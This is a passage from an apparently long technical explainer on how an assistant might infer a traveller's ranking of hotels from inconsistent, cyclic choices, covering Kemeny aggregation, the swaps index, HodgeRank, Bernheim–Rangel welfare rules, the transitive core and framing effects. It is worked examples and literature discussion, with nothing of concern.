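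*Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) defends non-expected utility theories by rejecting consequentialism. On Machina's view, people whose preferences violate independence have in effect consumed the risks they have run. Those risks can still affect what they want next, much as lunch affects what someone wants for dinner.

This would protect the traveller after the draw. Suppose the assistant judges the switch from C to B as part of a plan it could have made at the start, to draw and then switch to B if C came up. That plan gives A a 1/3 chance and B a 2/3 chance. It scores zero against the original lottery, as every lottery over the three hotels does. The switch gains nothing and costs $5, so the assistant refuses it.

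The result is the same as with resolute choice, but for a different reason. A resolute traveller keeps to the plan despite still preferring B, whereas Machina's traveller, having already had a chance of B, no longer prefers it enough to pay for it.

This is easier to believe of a group than of one person. If three friends draw lots for a hotel, the friend who wanted B can't fairly demand another draw, because B had its chance. A single traveller owes nobody that kind of fairness. The record shows that this person usually prefers B to C, and it contains no evidence that an assistant's random draw would change that. The assistant would need such evidence before relying on a change.

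### Leaving a booking to chance

Even if the draw is final, the traveller may not want the assistant to choose at random. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, Brandl and colleagues say that whether people will accept a lottery depends partly on how much randomness it involves and how averse they are to risk. They expect strong resistance to choosing a president this way, and much less to choosing where coworkers have lunch each day. The results of a daily lottery even out over time, unlike the result of a single draw.

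If the traveller prefers one hotel to each of the others, a maximal lottery always picks that hotel. Most people probably have no real cycle among hotels, so the choice would rarely be random, except when there are ties or noise in their records.

The case for a draw is weaker for a person who does have a cycle than for a group. Friends who disagree have a reason to accept a lottery, because it gives each of them a chance. For one person, its only advantage is that they prefer no alternative to it, and a slight dislike of uncertainty removes that advantage. The lottery ties with each hotel, so a traveller with this dislike would prefer any of the hotels to the lottery. Their preferences then violate the convexity condition, and the proof that a maximal lottery exists no longer applies. The assistant could reduce the problem by making the draw immediately and telling the traveller only which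 hotel it had booked, but it would have no good answer if they asked why it had picked that one.

A traveller with regular trips could avoid the randomness. Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities in a lottery can also be shares of something divisible, such as time or money. Over six similar trips, the assistant could book A twice, B once and C three times. This assumes that the traveller neither enjoys variety nor minds changing hotels, because φ accounts for neither. The assistant would still have to keep each booking fixed, since the traveller would prefer B on all three trips to C.

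## How is the nearest consistent ordering found?

An assistant that wants to repair the traveller's preferences has six rankings of A, B and C to choose from. In 1959 the mathematician John Kemeny proposed a rule for combining several people's rankings into one, and it works for one person's choices too. The rule is to take the ranking that contradicts the fewest choices. For the traveller's 30 choices, the count is:

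| Ranking, best first | Contradicted choices between A and B | Between B and C | Between A and C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| C, A, B | 2 | 7 | 4 | 13 |
| B, C, A | 8 | 3 | 4 | 15 |
| A, C, B | 2 | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| B, A, C | 8 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| C, B, A | 8 | 7 | 4 | 19 |

The nearest ordering is A, B, C, which contradicts 11 of the traveller's 30 choices. Nine of these contradictions arise because the traveller sometimes chose both ways within a pair. Even a rule that followed the more frequent choice in every pair would contradict 2 + 3 + 4 = 9 choices. The cycle adds the other two. Eleven is still a lot, since the nearest ordering can never contradict more than 15. Every choice contradicts either a ranking or its reverse, so one of the two must contradict at most half of the choices.

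Counting contradictions makes most sense if the traveller has a true ranking and sometimes slips. If every choice has the same chance of being a slip, the ranking with the fewest contradictions also makes the record most likely. With a slip rate of 20%, the record would be 16 times as likely under A, B, C as under C, A, B. But at that rate, only about 3% of records would contain 11 or more slips. At a slip rate of 11 in 30, which fits the record best, the record is only about three times as likely under A, B, C.

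That margin is thin enough that two different choices out of 30 could move C from last place to first. If the traveller had chosen C over A seven times instead of six, the two rankings would tie at 12 contradictions each. If the traveller had also chosen B over C six times instead of seven, the ranking C, A, B would win with 11 contradictions against 13.

### Reversing the fewest arrows

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains an equivalent calculation. Each hotel has an arrow to every hotel it beats, labelled with the margin. The traveller's arrows run from A to B (6), from B to C (4) and from C to A (2). These form a circle, so any ranking has to reverse at least one of them, and each reversed arrow adds its margin to the nine unavoidable contradictions. Reversing the arrow from C to A adds the least, for a total of 11. Computer scientists call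 this the feedback arc set problem, which is to find the set of arrows with the smallest total margin that can be removed or reversed so that no circle remains.

With a single circle, reversing the weakest arrow always gives the nearest consistent ordering. The hotel that won that comparison then goes to the bottom, so C comes last even though it beat the hotel at the top.

With more hotels, circles can share arrows, and then reversing the weakest arrow in each circle may not give the nearest consistent ordering. Suppose that in another record, A beats B by 6, B beats both C and D by 8, and C and D each beat A by 4. This makes two circles, one through C and one through D. Reversing the weakest arrow in each overturns a total margin of 4 + 4 = 8. Reversing the arrow from A to B breaks both circles and overturns a margin of only 6.

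### How hard is it with a longer list?

The assistant could try every ranking. Ten hotels have 3,628,800 rankings, which a computer can check in seconds, but 20 hotels have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. Researchers proved in 1989 that Kemeny's problem is NP-hard, like calculating the money pump index exactly. It remains hard even when the record covers every pair and has no ties.

Finding the nearest ordering is hard even when the preferences combine only three rankings. For example, a traveller might rank hotels separately by room, walk and price, and prefer whichever of two hotels is better on at least two of the three. With only two rankings the problem is easy, because either one is a nearest ordering. In 2001 researchers proved that the problem is hard with four rankings, but the case of three stayed open until Peters settled it in July 2026. The OpenAI model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the proof in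 about four hours, building on its own earlier proof for five rankings. Madarasi (2026) independently proved the same result in *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings*.

Both proofs turn another hard problem, called MAX CUT, into a ranking problem. MAX CUT asks how to split the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. In Peters's version, the steps are:

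1. Replace each point with six blocks of options whose majority preferences contain overlapping circles. Exactly two orders of the six blocks do the least damage, and they do equally little, so picking one of them amounts to putting the point in one of the two groups.
2. For each link, add two more options. They fit into the ranking at a slightly lower cost if the two ends of the link are in different groups.
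3. Find the nearest ordering and read off the groups. They are the best possible split.

A fast method for finding nearest orderings would therefore solve MAX CUT quickly too, and nobody has a fast method for that.

Madarasi shows that it is also hard to confirm that a proposed ordering is the nearest one, even with three rankings. An assistant with a long list could give the traveller a good ranking but might have no quick way to prove that there isn't a better one.

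The nearest ordering is easy to find when more than two thirds of the input rankings agree about every pair. The majority preferences then cannot form a cycle, so they are already the nearest ordering. This depends on each input being consistent. If a person followed the full cycle in nine rounds out of ten, every pair would have a 90% majority, but the majority preferences would still form a cycle.

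For hotels, the difficulty is mostly theoretical, because comparing every pair on a list of 20 takes at least 190 choices, and few travellers will make that many for a weekend away.

### Choices from longer lists

Booking sites show lists, so a real record will include choices from more than two hotels. Apesteguia and Ballester, in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, extend Kemeny's count to lists of any length. If the person chose the hotel that a ranking puts third on the list, two better hotels were available, and the choice counts as two "swaps" against that ranking. The swaps index is the smallest average number of swaps that any ranking can achieve:

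I(f) = min over P of Σ f(M, x) × (number of options in M that P ranks above x)

Here P is a consistent ranking, M is a list of options, and f(M, x) is the share of all observations in which the person faced list M and chose x. The ranking that reaches the minimum is called the swaps preference. With two options, a choice counts as zero swaps or one, so the traveller's swaps preference is the same as Kemeny's ranking (A, B, C), and the index is 11/30, or about 0.37.

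One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples contains a cycle. With hotels in place of their options, and 5% for the share they call α, it looks like this:

| Hotels on offer | Choice | Share of observations | Swaps under A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | 45% | 0 |
| B and C | B | 45% | 0 |
| A, B and C | B | 5% | 1 |
| A and C | C | 5% | 1 |

The ranking A, B, C scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. Every other ranking puts B above A or C above B, so it scores at least 0.45. A, B, C is therefore the swaps preference.

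But this person never chose A when C was available. They took C when offered only A and C, and B when offered all three. The method ranks A above C only because of how each compares with B. That is reasonable if the person has a single ranking. If their preferences really are cyclic, the method replaces the only direct evidence about A and C with an inference that assumes transitivity, which those preferences violate.

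### When does it recover a true ranking?

Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that if a person has a true ranking but makes mistakes, that ranking is a swaps preference under one condition. For every pair of options, across all the lists that contain both, the person must choose the better option at least as often as the worse one, and more often if they have ever faced the pair on its own. If the record also includes every possible list, the true ranking is the only swaps preference.

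The proof is short:

1. Take any ranking other than the true one. Somewhere in it, two neighbouring options are in the wrong order.
2. Exchange them. Because they are neighbours, this changes the swap count only for observations in which both were available and the person chose one of them.
3. Each choice of the better option now costs one swap less, and each choice of the worse option costs one more. The person chose the better option at least as often, so the total cannot rise.
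4. Repeat until the ranking is the true one. The total has never risen along the way, so no ranking has a lower total than the true one.

Many models of mistakes meet the condition. In one, the person adds an independent, identically distributed random error to each option's value and chooses the option with the highest total. In another, the person usually chooses the best option but occasionally picks another at random.

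The condition fails for people who overlook options. Suppose A is the traveller's favourite, but the site puts it on the second page, where the traveller looks only 20% of the time. The other 80% of the time they book B from the first page, so the swaps preference ranks B above A. Apesteguia and Ballester suggest giving different pairs of options different weights, but to set those weights the assistant must know what the traveller noticed, and a log of what appeared on screen would help with that.

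*The Swaps Index for Consumer Choice* (Lu and Netzer, 2023) extends the theorem to shoppers who can buy any quantity of each good. It also shows that recovery fails in a model of limited attention. Recovery can still work when presentation affects choices, but only for certain kinds of effects, and only if those effects average out across the ways of presenting the options. They cannot average out if a website always shows the share of satisfied guests.

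Every choice in the record was between two hotels, so overlooked options are not the traveller's problem. The record fails the theorem's condition because a true ranking that met it would have to put A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible. The theorem can therefore support the ordering A, B, C only if the preference for C over A is due to chance and would disappear over more choices. That is plausible because the preference is weak, but the record does not show it, so the assistant has to assume it.

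Choices from longer lists could change the result. If the traveller also chose from all three hotels on three occasions and took A each time, A would lead C by 7 to 6 across the lists that contain both, and the ranking A, B, C would meet the condition. But this assumes that the traveller's preferences stay the same when the list is longer, and the preferences of Butler and Pogrebna's students often changed.

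The theorem assumes that a person has a consistent ranking but makes mistakes in acting on it, and it gives a way to find that ranking. It does not show that the person has one. The swaps index returns a ranking even for someone who stands by their cyclic preferences, just as it does for someone who chose inconsistently by mistake.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) takes more account of this possibility. Its method, usually called HodgeRank, splits a record into a part that fits a ranking and a part that is cyclic, and measures both.

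The method gives each hotel a score. It chooses the scores by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared differences between the score gaps and the margins in the record. The traveller's margins, as shares of the ten choices, are 0.6 for A over B, 0.4 for B over C and 0.2 for C over A.

Around the circle, these add up to 1.2, where margins that came from scores would add up to zero. The method spreads this excess evenly, giving 0.4 to each comparison, and subtracts it:

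| Comparison | Margin | Part that fits a ranking | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| B over C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| C over A | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| **Sum of squares** | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.48 |

Removing the cyclic part leaves A ahead of both other hotels by 0.2, with B and C tied. The cyclic part accounts for 0.48 of the 0.56 total of the squared margins, or about 86%. Jiang and colleagues call this share the cyclicity ratio.

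For comparison, if a traveller tossed a coin for every choice, the average ratio for three hotels would be one third. When Jiang and colleagues ranked six films from Netflix ratings, their best version had a ratio of 0.30, but they still warned against trusting the order of two of the films, *Witness* and *October Sky*. When the cyclic part is large, they regard it as integral to the data and see no reason to think the ranking is more informative than the cycle. On that view, the assistant should not present A as the traveller's favourite hotel based on this record. However, a high ratio does not prove that the cycle is stable, because the ratio does not reflect the number of choices behind the margins, which here is only ten per pair.

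The ranking is easy to compute. When the record covers every pair equally often, the assistant only has to count each option's wins, an eighteenth-century voting method called the Borda count. A has 8 + 4 = 12 wins, B has 2 + 7 = 9 and C has 3 + 6 = 9. When some pairs are missing, the assistant has to solve a set of linear equations, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of options. Ranking a thousand hotels would take about a billion steps, which a computer can do quickly.

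On longer lists, the split can also show where the cycles are. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, gourmets can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. A traveller might likewise have cyclic preferences among three similar hotels but still clearly prefer all of them to a hostel. The assistant could then rely on the ranking for large differences and ignore it for small ones.

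Kemeny's method always puts a hotel first if it beats every other, but least squares may not. Suppose another traveller chose A over B 6 times out of 10, A over C 6 times out of 10, and B over C all 10 times. These preferences contain no cycle, and A beats both of the others. But A has 12 wins in total and B has 14, so least squares puts B first. An assistant that used least squares for repairs would be correcting someone whose preferences were already consistent.

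In return, least squares reacts less abruptly to small changes in the choices. If the traveller in the main example had chosen C over A once more, the wins would be 11 for A, 10 for C and 9 for B. Under least squares, C would move up slightly, whereas Kemeny's method would produce a tie between an ordering with C first and one with C last.

Jiang and colleagues cite a theorem by Saari and Merlin that limits how much the two rankings can disagree. The option that Kemeny's method ranks first always has a higher Borda score than the option it ranks last, and Kemeny's method always ranks the option with the highest Borda score above the one with the lowest. Otherwise, the two rankings can differ in any way.

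### Measures made for shopping

Economists who study purchases have other measures of how inconsistent someone is. Three are easy to compare using the household from the money pump index example. The household bought basket 1 for $11 when basket 2 cost $8, and later bought basket 2 for $9 when basket 1 cost $7.

- **Afriat's index** shrinks every budget by the same percentage until the contradiction disappears. A cut of just over 22% is enough, because the $9 budget in the second month then falls below $7 and no longer covers basket 1.
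- **Varian's index** can shrink each budget by a different percentage. It has to cut only the second, so the average cut is about 11%.
- **The Houtman–Maks index** discards as few observations as possible. Here it discards one purchase of the two.

These measures also imply different rankings. Afriat's and Varian's put basket 1 above basket 2, because removing the second month's evidence takes a smaller budget adjustment. Houtman–Maks gives no reason to prefer either month. Apesteguia and Ballester object that Afriat's and Varian's results depend on prices, which need not reflect what is better for the person.

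According to *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026), Afriat's index is the most common of these measures. It is also the easiest to compute, since the other two are NP-hard, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025). But Afriat's index works by shrinking budgets, and the traveller's record has none. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses Houtman–Maks because shrinking budgets in its setting would require some arbitrary decisions. For choices between pairs, Houtman–Maks gives the same answer as Kemeny. Here, both discard 11 choices and keep the order A, B, C.

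The choice of measure can change how consistent a person appears. Apesteguia and Ballester applied several measures to an earlier experiment in which 128 children and young adults each chose from 11 lists of bundles of two goods. All the measures agreed about the 70 participants who were perfectly consistent. For the other 58, the swaps index ordered people almost exactly as Houtman–Maks did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but its correlation with Afriat's index was only 0.51. One participant looked fairly consistent on Afriat's index, which needed a cut of just 12.5%, but had made three mistakes and passed over six better bundles in making them.

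For shoppers who can buy any quantity, the idea of a nearest ordering can fail. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (Chen, Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes a shopper who spends $12 on one basket when a second would have cost $9. Later the shopper spends $12 on the second when the first would also have cost exactly $12. These choices contradict each other, but they would not if the first basket had cost a cent more on the second occasion, because the shopper could not have afforded it. That cent changes the number of purchases Houtman–Maks discards from one to zero. Afriat's index changes smoothly, but it gives a perfect score in both cases.

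Chen and colleagues prove that no measure can avoid both problems if it tests whether purchases fit some continuous utility function that always rises with quantity. They also show that for most standard measures there is usually no best-fitting function of this kind, because another can always be found that fits slightly better. By contrast, a list of three hotels has only six rankings without ties, so one of them must be nearest, or several must be equally near.

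### Nearest by which measure?

Carpentiere, Giarlotta and Watson (2023), in *A rational measure of irrationality*, divide the task into three steps: decide which behaviour counts as rational, decide how to measure distance from it, and calculate that distance. Kemeny's method, the swaps index and least squares differ at the second step, but the first can matter more. In Carpentiere and colleagues' basic version, a person may choose nothing from a list, and behaviour counts as rational if any preference explains it, transitive or not. Someone who always took A over B, B over C and C over A, and booked nothing when all three hotels had rooms, would be at distance zero, so an assistant using this standard would find nothing to repair. Carpentiere and colleagues also offer a version that gives more credit to preferences closer to transitive.

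The record does not determine where C belongs, even if the assistant insists on a transitive ranking. Kemeny's method ranks C strictly last, and least squares ties it with B. The maximal lottery, which keeps the cycle, gives C the highest probability of the three. If A is full, the assistant would book B under Kemeny's ranking. Least squares would give it no reason to choose B over C, although the traveller chose B in seven of the ten direct comparisons between them. If B is full, both rankings favour A, but a maximal lottery over A and C would always select C, which the traveller usually chose over A.

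## How much can be kept without forcing a full ordering?

The assistant can keep the comparisons that the traveller's choices clearly support and leave the rest open, without deciding where C belongs. Economists have two main methods for this. To see how they work, suppose the traveller always makes the more frequent choice in each pair, taking A over B, B over C and C over A.

### Ranking by what the person never chooses

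Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. If the record contains only choices between pairs, this rule reproduces the cycle. The traveller never took B when A was available, C when B was available, or A when C was available. Each hotel therefore ranks below another, and the assistant still can't use the ranking to decide which one to book.

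That changes if the traveller has also chosen from all three hotels at once. Suppose they picked A:

- A still ranks above B, because the traveller has never taken B when A was available.
- B still ranks above C, because the traveller has never taken C when B was available.
- A and C are now unranked, because the traveller took C from the pair but A from the full list.

With rooms at all three hotels, the assistant books A. With rooms only at A and C, it may book either.

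Choosing from the full list breaks the cycle whichever hotel the traveller picks. Picking B would have cancelled the preference for A over B, and picking C would have cancelled the preference for B over C. Kemeny's rule reverses the preference with the narrowest margin. Here the traveller's choice determines which preference is dropped, and the assistant leaves that pair unranked instead of reversing it.

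The same reasoning works for a circle of any length. Suppose each option in the circle ranked above the next. If the person chose from the whole circle at once, they would have to take one option even though the option ranked above it was available. That contradicts the ranking, so the circle cannot exist. This proof requires knowing what the person would choose from every possible list, or at least being able to predict it reliably.

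Bernheim and Rangel also prove that a planner who ranks options this way cannot become a money pump. But the planner must not treat unranked options as equally good. Suppose the assistant holds A and accepts a free switch to C because the two are unranked. It then pays $5 to move up to B and another $5 to return to A, and the traveller has lost $10. To avoid this, it has to refuse the free switch. Oddly, an assistant holding C would refuse to pay $5 to go straight to A, but it would pay $10 to get there through B.

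### Never overruling a choice

Under this rule, whatever the person picks from a list counts as one of the best options on it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other ranking with this property can settle more comparisons. They treat a choice as a guide to what is good for the person simply because the person made it, without assuming that it reveals a deeper preference. The rule therefore makes sense even for a traveller who stands by their cyclic choices.

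The rule can also approve options that the person did not pick. When only A and C have rooms, A is acceptable even though the traveller always takes C from that pair. Bernheim and Rangel defend this with the example of a shopper who takes strawberry jam whenever there is one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. The rule accepts both strawberry and buying nothing. Buying nothing could be best because the shopper chose it, but strawberry could also be best because the shopper chose it whenever the decision was simple.

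Hotels X and Y also remain unranked, because the person chose each under one of the two wordings. The assistant could rank them only by discarding one of those choices. Bernheim later wrote that he no longer agreed with every position in the earlier work, but he still considered the method, with some reinterpretation, a practical foundation for judging what is good for people who choose inconsistently.

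### Checking every third option

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, starts from a different assumption, that the person has a true, consistent ranking but sometimes chooses by mistake. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if the person's choices pass two tests for every option z:

- If z is at least as good as x, then z is also at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is also at least as good as z.

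In the traveller's cycle, the transitive core does not rank A above B. The traveller prefers C to A, so the first test requires C to be at least as good as B, but the traveller prefers B to C. The other two preferences fail in the same way, so the transitive core of a pure three-way cycle ranks no option above another.

Nishimura proves that the transitive core is the only method that always gives a transitive result and meets six conditions, provided the record covers every pair of the options being compared:

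- **Prudence:** it ranks x at least as high as y only if the person's choices already do.
- **Principle of revealed preferences:** it keeps any preference that is not part of a cycle.
- **Neutrality:** renaming the options changes only the names in the result.
- **Inverse:** reversing every preference reverses the result.
- **Downward consistency:** a ranking that holds among many options also holds when some of the others are removed.
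- **Upward consistency:** a ranking that holds when the method considers each third option separately also holds when it considers them all together.

Prudence and neutrality alone explain why the three hotels stay unranked. If we rename A as B, B as C, and C as A, the traveller's cycle stays the same, so a neutral method that ranks A above B must also rank B above C and C above A. By transitivity, B would then rank at least as high as A, which violates prudence because the traveller never chose B over A.

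The transitive core can keep more when there are other hotels besides the three in the cycle. If the traveller prefers A, B and C to a fourth hotel, D, all three of those preferences survive. Or suppose there are five hotels, numbered from the best room and longest walk to the plainest room and shortest walk. The traveller prefers the lower number in every pair, except that they prefer hotel 5 to hotel 1. Every preference here belongs to some cycle, so a method that discarded all such preferences would keep nothing. The transitive core still ranks 2 above 3 and 3 above 4. But it doesn't rank hotel 1 or hotel 5 against any other hotel, so hotel 5 remains a candidate despite losing three of its four comparisons.

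Even with prudence, the method can turn a tie into a preference. Suppose three identical hotels are 10, 12 and 16 minutes from the station, and another traveller is indifferent whenever the difference is five minutes or less. This person is indifferent between the 10- and 12-minute hotels and between the 12- and 16-minute hotels, but prefers the 10-minute hotel to the 16-minute one. The transitive core ranks the 10-minute hotel above the 12-minute one, because the 16-minute hotel is as good as the 12-minute one but not as good as the 10-minute one. That seems reasonable if the person would rather walk less and doesn't notice two minutes. The traveller in the main example also ignores small differences in the walk, but then chooses by the room, so their choices show strict preferences, and the transitive core keeps none of them.

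### When the methods disagree

Both methods can contradict the nearest ordering, and they can disagree with each other. Apesteguia and Ballester show this with the person who chose A over B and B over C in 45% of observations each, and in the other 10% took B from all three hotels or C over A, equally often. Three methods give these results:

| Pair | Swaps preference | Never chosen when the other was available | Transitive core |
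|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A above B | Unranked | B above A |
| B and C | B above C | B above C | Unranked |
| A and C | A above C | C above A | Unranked |

The swaps preference depends on how often the person made each choice, so A's nine-to-one lead over B outweighs the exceptions. It ranks A above B and B above C, which puts A above C.

Bernheim and Rangel's rule compares A and C using only the lists that contain both. The person never chose A from those lists, so C ranks above A. The rule also ignores frequency, so a single choice of B when A was available keeps A from ranking above B, however many times the person chose A over B.

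The transitive core also ignores how often the person chooses each option. Apesteguia and Ballester treat A and B as tied because the person has chosen each when the other was available. Comparing both with C then breaks the tie in favour of B, since the person prefers B to C and C to A.

That last result is hard to defend. If only A and B had rooms, the assistant would book B for someone who took A every time they faced that pair. The problem comes from treating a nine-to-one record as a tie. Bouacida and Martin (2020), in *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, apply the transitive core differently, dropping any pair in which the person has chosen both ways. Their version would leave all three hotels unranked.

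Ignoring frequency also causes trouble with the traveller's actual record, in which each hotel was sometimes chosen over each of the others. Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank any hotel above another, even though the traveller chose A over B eight times out of ten. If we count mixed choices as ties, as Nishimura suggests, the transitive core would rank all three hotels equally.

Either method can yield more only if the assistant first decides which choices to ignore as noise. Treating the more frequent choice as fixed already means ignoring 9 of the traveller's 30 choices, compared with 11 for the nearest ordering, so much of the repair happens before the cautious method begins.

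### Which preferences is the person sure of?

Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018) extend the idea to lotteries in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*. They want to separate the comparisons a person makes confidently from those hard enough to produce contradictions. Their rational core is the largest part of the person's preferences that satisfies independence and fits with the rest of them. For example, if the person prefers p to q, and q ranks above r in the core, the person must also prefer p to r.

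They prove that the assistant can find this part in two steps. It first takes the transitive core, then keeps only the comparisons that still hold when it mixes both options, in the same proportion, with any third option. The second step drops a preference for a sure prize over a gamble if the person switches when both chances of winning are reduced by the same factor, because reducing the chances is the same as mixing each option with a chance of getting nothing. The order matters because reversing the steps can leave some comparisons that the rational core excludes.

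Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok also show that, under mild conditions, the rational core cannot contain preference reversals between choices and prices. They suggest that such reversals come from comparisons people are unsure about, but they define confidence by consistency rather than measuring it. Tversky's student chose gamble e over gamble a 85% of the time, as reliably as the student chose between any two neighbouring gambles, so a person need not be hesitant about a preference that is part of a cycle.

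For the three hotels, the rational core is no help, because it can only remove comparisons from the transitive core, which had none.

### How much guidance remains?

In practice, the two main methods usually leave less open than the traveller's case suggests. Bouacida and Martin applied them to an experiment in which 102 students chose between plans for receiving €48 in instalments. The students chose from every possible list within each of two sets of four plans. For the 54 students who contradicted themselves, Bernheim and Rangel's rule kept 80% of the comparisons and the transitive core kept 76%. The lists averaged about 2.5 plans, which the methods narrowed to averages of 1.32 and 1.38 respectively.

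Bouacida and Martin also studied ten years of grocery purchases by 1,193 Americans living alone. All of the shoppers contradicted themselves, but both methods kept about 99% of the comparisons between baskets. The proof that Bernheim and Rangel's rule avoids cycles doesn't apply here, because shoppers never face every possible list. The rule produced a cycle for 19% of the shoppers, while the transitive core produced none.

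These results may overstate how much guidance an assistant would get from a person's choices. Each student faced each list only once, and a longer record would probably contain more cases where a student chose one option over another and later did the reverse. Bouacida and Martin expect choices to give less guidance when someone is manipulating how options appear, as a booking site might.

The number of comparisons kept can also be a misleading guide to whether the assistant knows which hotel to book. With the fourth hotel, D, at the bottom, the transitive core keeps three of the six comparisons, but the assistant still has to choose between A, B and C. If D were the traveller's favourite, the core would still keep three, and the assistant would know to book D.

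Nishimura mentions that ranking options by how many others they beat fills the gaps without ever contradicting the transitive core. In the five-hotel example, hotels 1 and 2 come joint first, with three wins each. But A, B and C each beat one of the other two, so they tie, which doesn't help the assistant decide.

Leaving a comparison open can still be useful if it prompts the assistant to ask the person. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, point out that people who must choose between options they cannot compare may pick at random, and so appear irrational when they later choose differently. The traveller's 6-to-4 record between C and A could have arisen this way. Benavoli and colleagues argue that AI systems should allow for incomplete preferences and defer to the person when uncertain.

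If the traveller already has a room, the assistant can keep it while waiting for an answer. The gap is more serious when the traveller has no booking, their phone is off, and A and C each have one room left. The assistant has to book one of them, and neither method gives it a reason to choose one over the other.

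## Which choice counts when the wording changes it?

To turn a cycle into a ranking, the assistant has to override at least one of the person's choices. Frames pose a different problem, because a person's choices can be consistent under each description but differ between descriptions. Suppose the traveller also considers hotel Z, which costs more than Y and satisfied only 90% of its guests. The traveller ranks the hotels X, Y, Z when the website reports the percentage of satisfied guests, but Y, X, Z when it reports the percentage of dissatisfied guests. Neither ranking contains a cycle, so the assistant must instead decide which one to use.

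If the agent counted choices, the result would depend on how often the website used each wording. If seven of the last ten trips used the satisfied wording, the nearest ordering would put X first, and if only three did, it would put Y first. Bernheim and Rangel make a similar objection to following whatever a person does most often, because an analyst can always invent more variations of one condition, and people may choose best under a rare one.

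### Recording the frame

Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, write a choice as c(A, f), where A is the list of options and f is the frame, such as the wording or the order of names on a ballot. A free breakfast is not a frame, because it changes what the traveller gets.

Bernheim and Rangel suggest a way to separate an option from its frame when someone else will make the decision. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour is part of the option. The wording on a website affects only the person who reads it. If the assistant books a room without showing the traveller the description, the traveller gets the same room, so the wording is part of the frame.

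An assistant that doesn't record frames can miss a simple explanation of a person's choices. In one of Salant and Rubinstein's examples, a person ranks three options, then picks the best one available when in a good mood and the worst when in a bad mood. The person sometimes picks the middle option from either pair that includes it, but never from all three. Without the moods, no ranking explains these choices, even one that leaves some options uncompared. If the middle option is never picked from all three, another option must rank above it, but then the person would never pick the middle option over that one. If the assistant also records the person's mood, one ranking explains every choice.

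Advertising can hide even more of what a person values. Suppose someone multiplies each hotel's value by the number of advertisements they have seen for it. With enough advertising, any hotel can beat any other, so we can learn nothing about the person's values from their choices alone. But if they choose Y after seeing twice as many advertisements for X as for Y, they must value Y more than twice as much as X.

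### Working back from a theory of mistakes

An assistant that records the frame still does not know which ranking to follow. *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2012) assumes that the person has one true ranking and that some mental process distorts it. An analyst proposes a process, then looks for true rankings from which that process could have produced all the observed ones.

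Suppose another traveller chooses among hotels P, Q and R, which a website always lists in that order. On Mondays this person's choices fit the ranking R, P, Q, and on Fridays they fit P, R, Q. Perhaps the person takes the first hotel that seems good enough, with standards that vary by the day, and goes back for the best one if none does. The assistant can then reason as follows:

1. On Monday the person passed over P and took R, so P was not good enough that day. R was either good enough or the best of a poor list, so it is better than P.
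2. When R was full on Monday, the person chose P over Q. Since P was not good enough, the person must have looked at Q, rejected it too, and gone back to the better of the two. P is therefore better than Q.
3. On Friday the person had lower standards and stopped at P before reaching R.

The true ranking must be R, P, Q. But the person might instead make small errors of judgement, which can only swap hotels that are next to each other in the true ranking. In that case, R, P, Q and P, R, Q explain the record equally well, and the assistant can't tell whether R or P is better.

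A theory of mistakes can even imply that a preference reported under every frame is wrong. Suppose someone ranks four hotels R, Q, P, S on one occasion and S, Q, P, R on another, with Q above P both times. Assume that anyone who reverses two hotels from their true order also reverses each one's order relative to every hotel between them. The true ranking cannot be R, Q, P, S, because the second report moves P above R without moving it above Q, which lies between them. Rubinstein and Salant show that only R, P, Q, S and S, P, Q, R fit, and both put P above Q. An assistant would need good evidence for such a theory before acting on it.

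For X and Y, the wording probably changes the choice because the size of the numbers changes how large the gap looks. We can't use this explanation to decide how much five more dissatisfied guests in every hundred should matter to this traveller, so we can't use it to call either choice the mistake.

### Discarding choices made under a misunderstanding

Bernheim and Rangel would discard a choice if the person misunderstood the options. They give the example of American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road and get hit by traffic from the right. Stepping out doesn't show that these visitors wanted to be hit. On this account, the mistake is a false belief about the options, and establishing it requires evidence beyond the choice itself, such as a test of what the person knew.

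The assistant could ask, "Out of every 100 guests, how many more were unhappy at X than at Y?" If the traveller gives the correct answer, five, under only one wording, the assistant has a reason to rely on the choice they made under that wording. If they answer correctly both times and still switch hotels, this test gives no reason to discard either choice.

### Learning from people who ignore the wording

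Other travellers' choices may help. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how to estimate what people prefer when each person has seen only one frame. Suppose a booking company randomly shows 1,000 travellers the satisfied wording and another 1,000 the dissatisfied wording. The percentages below come from Goldin and Reck's own example, which is about online privacy:

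| Wording | Choose X | Choose Y |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied guests | 650 | 350 |
| Dissatisfied guests | 400 | 600 |

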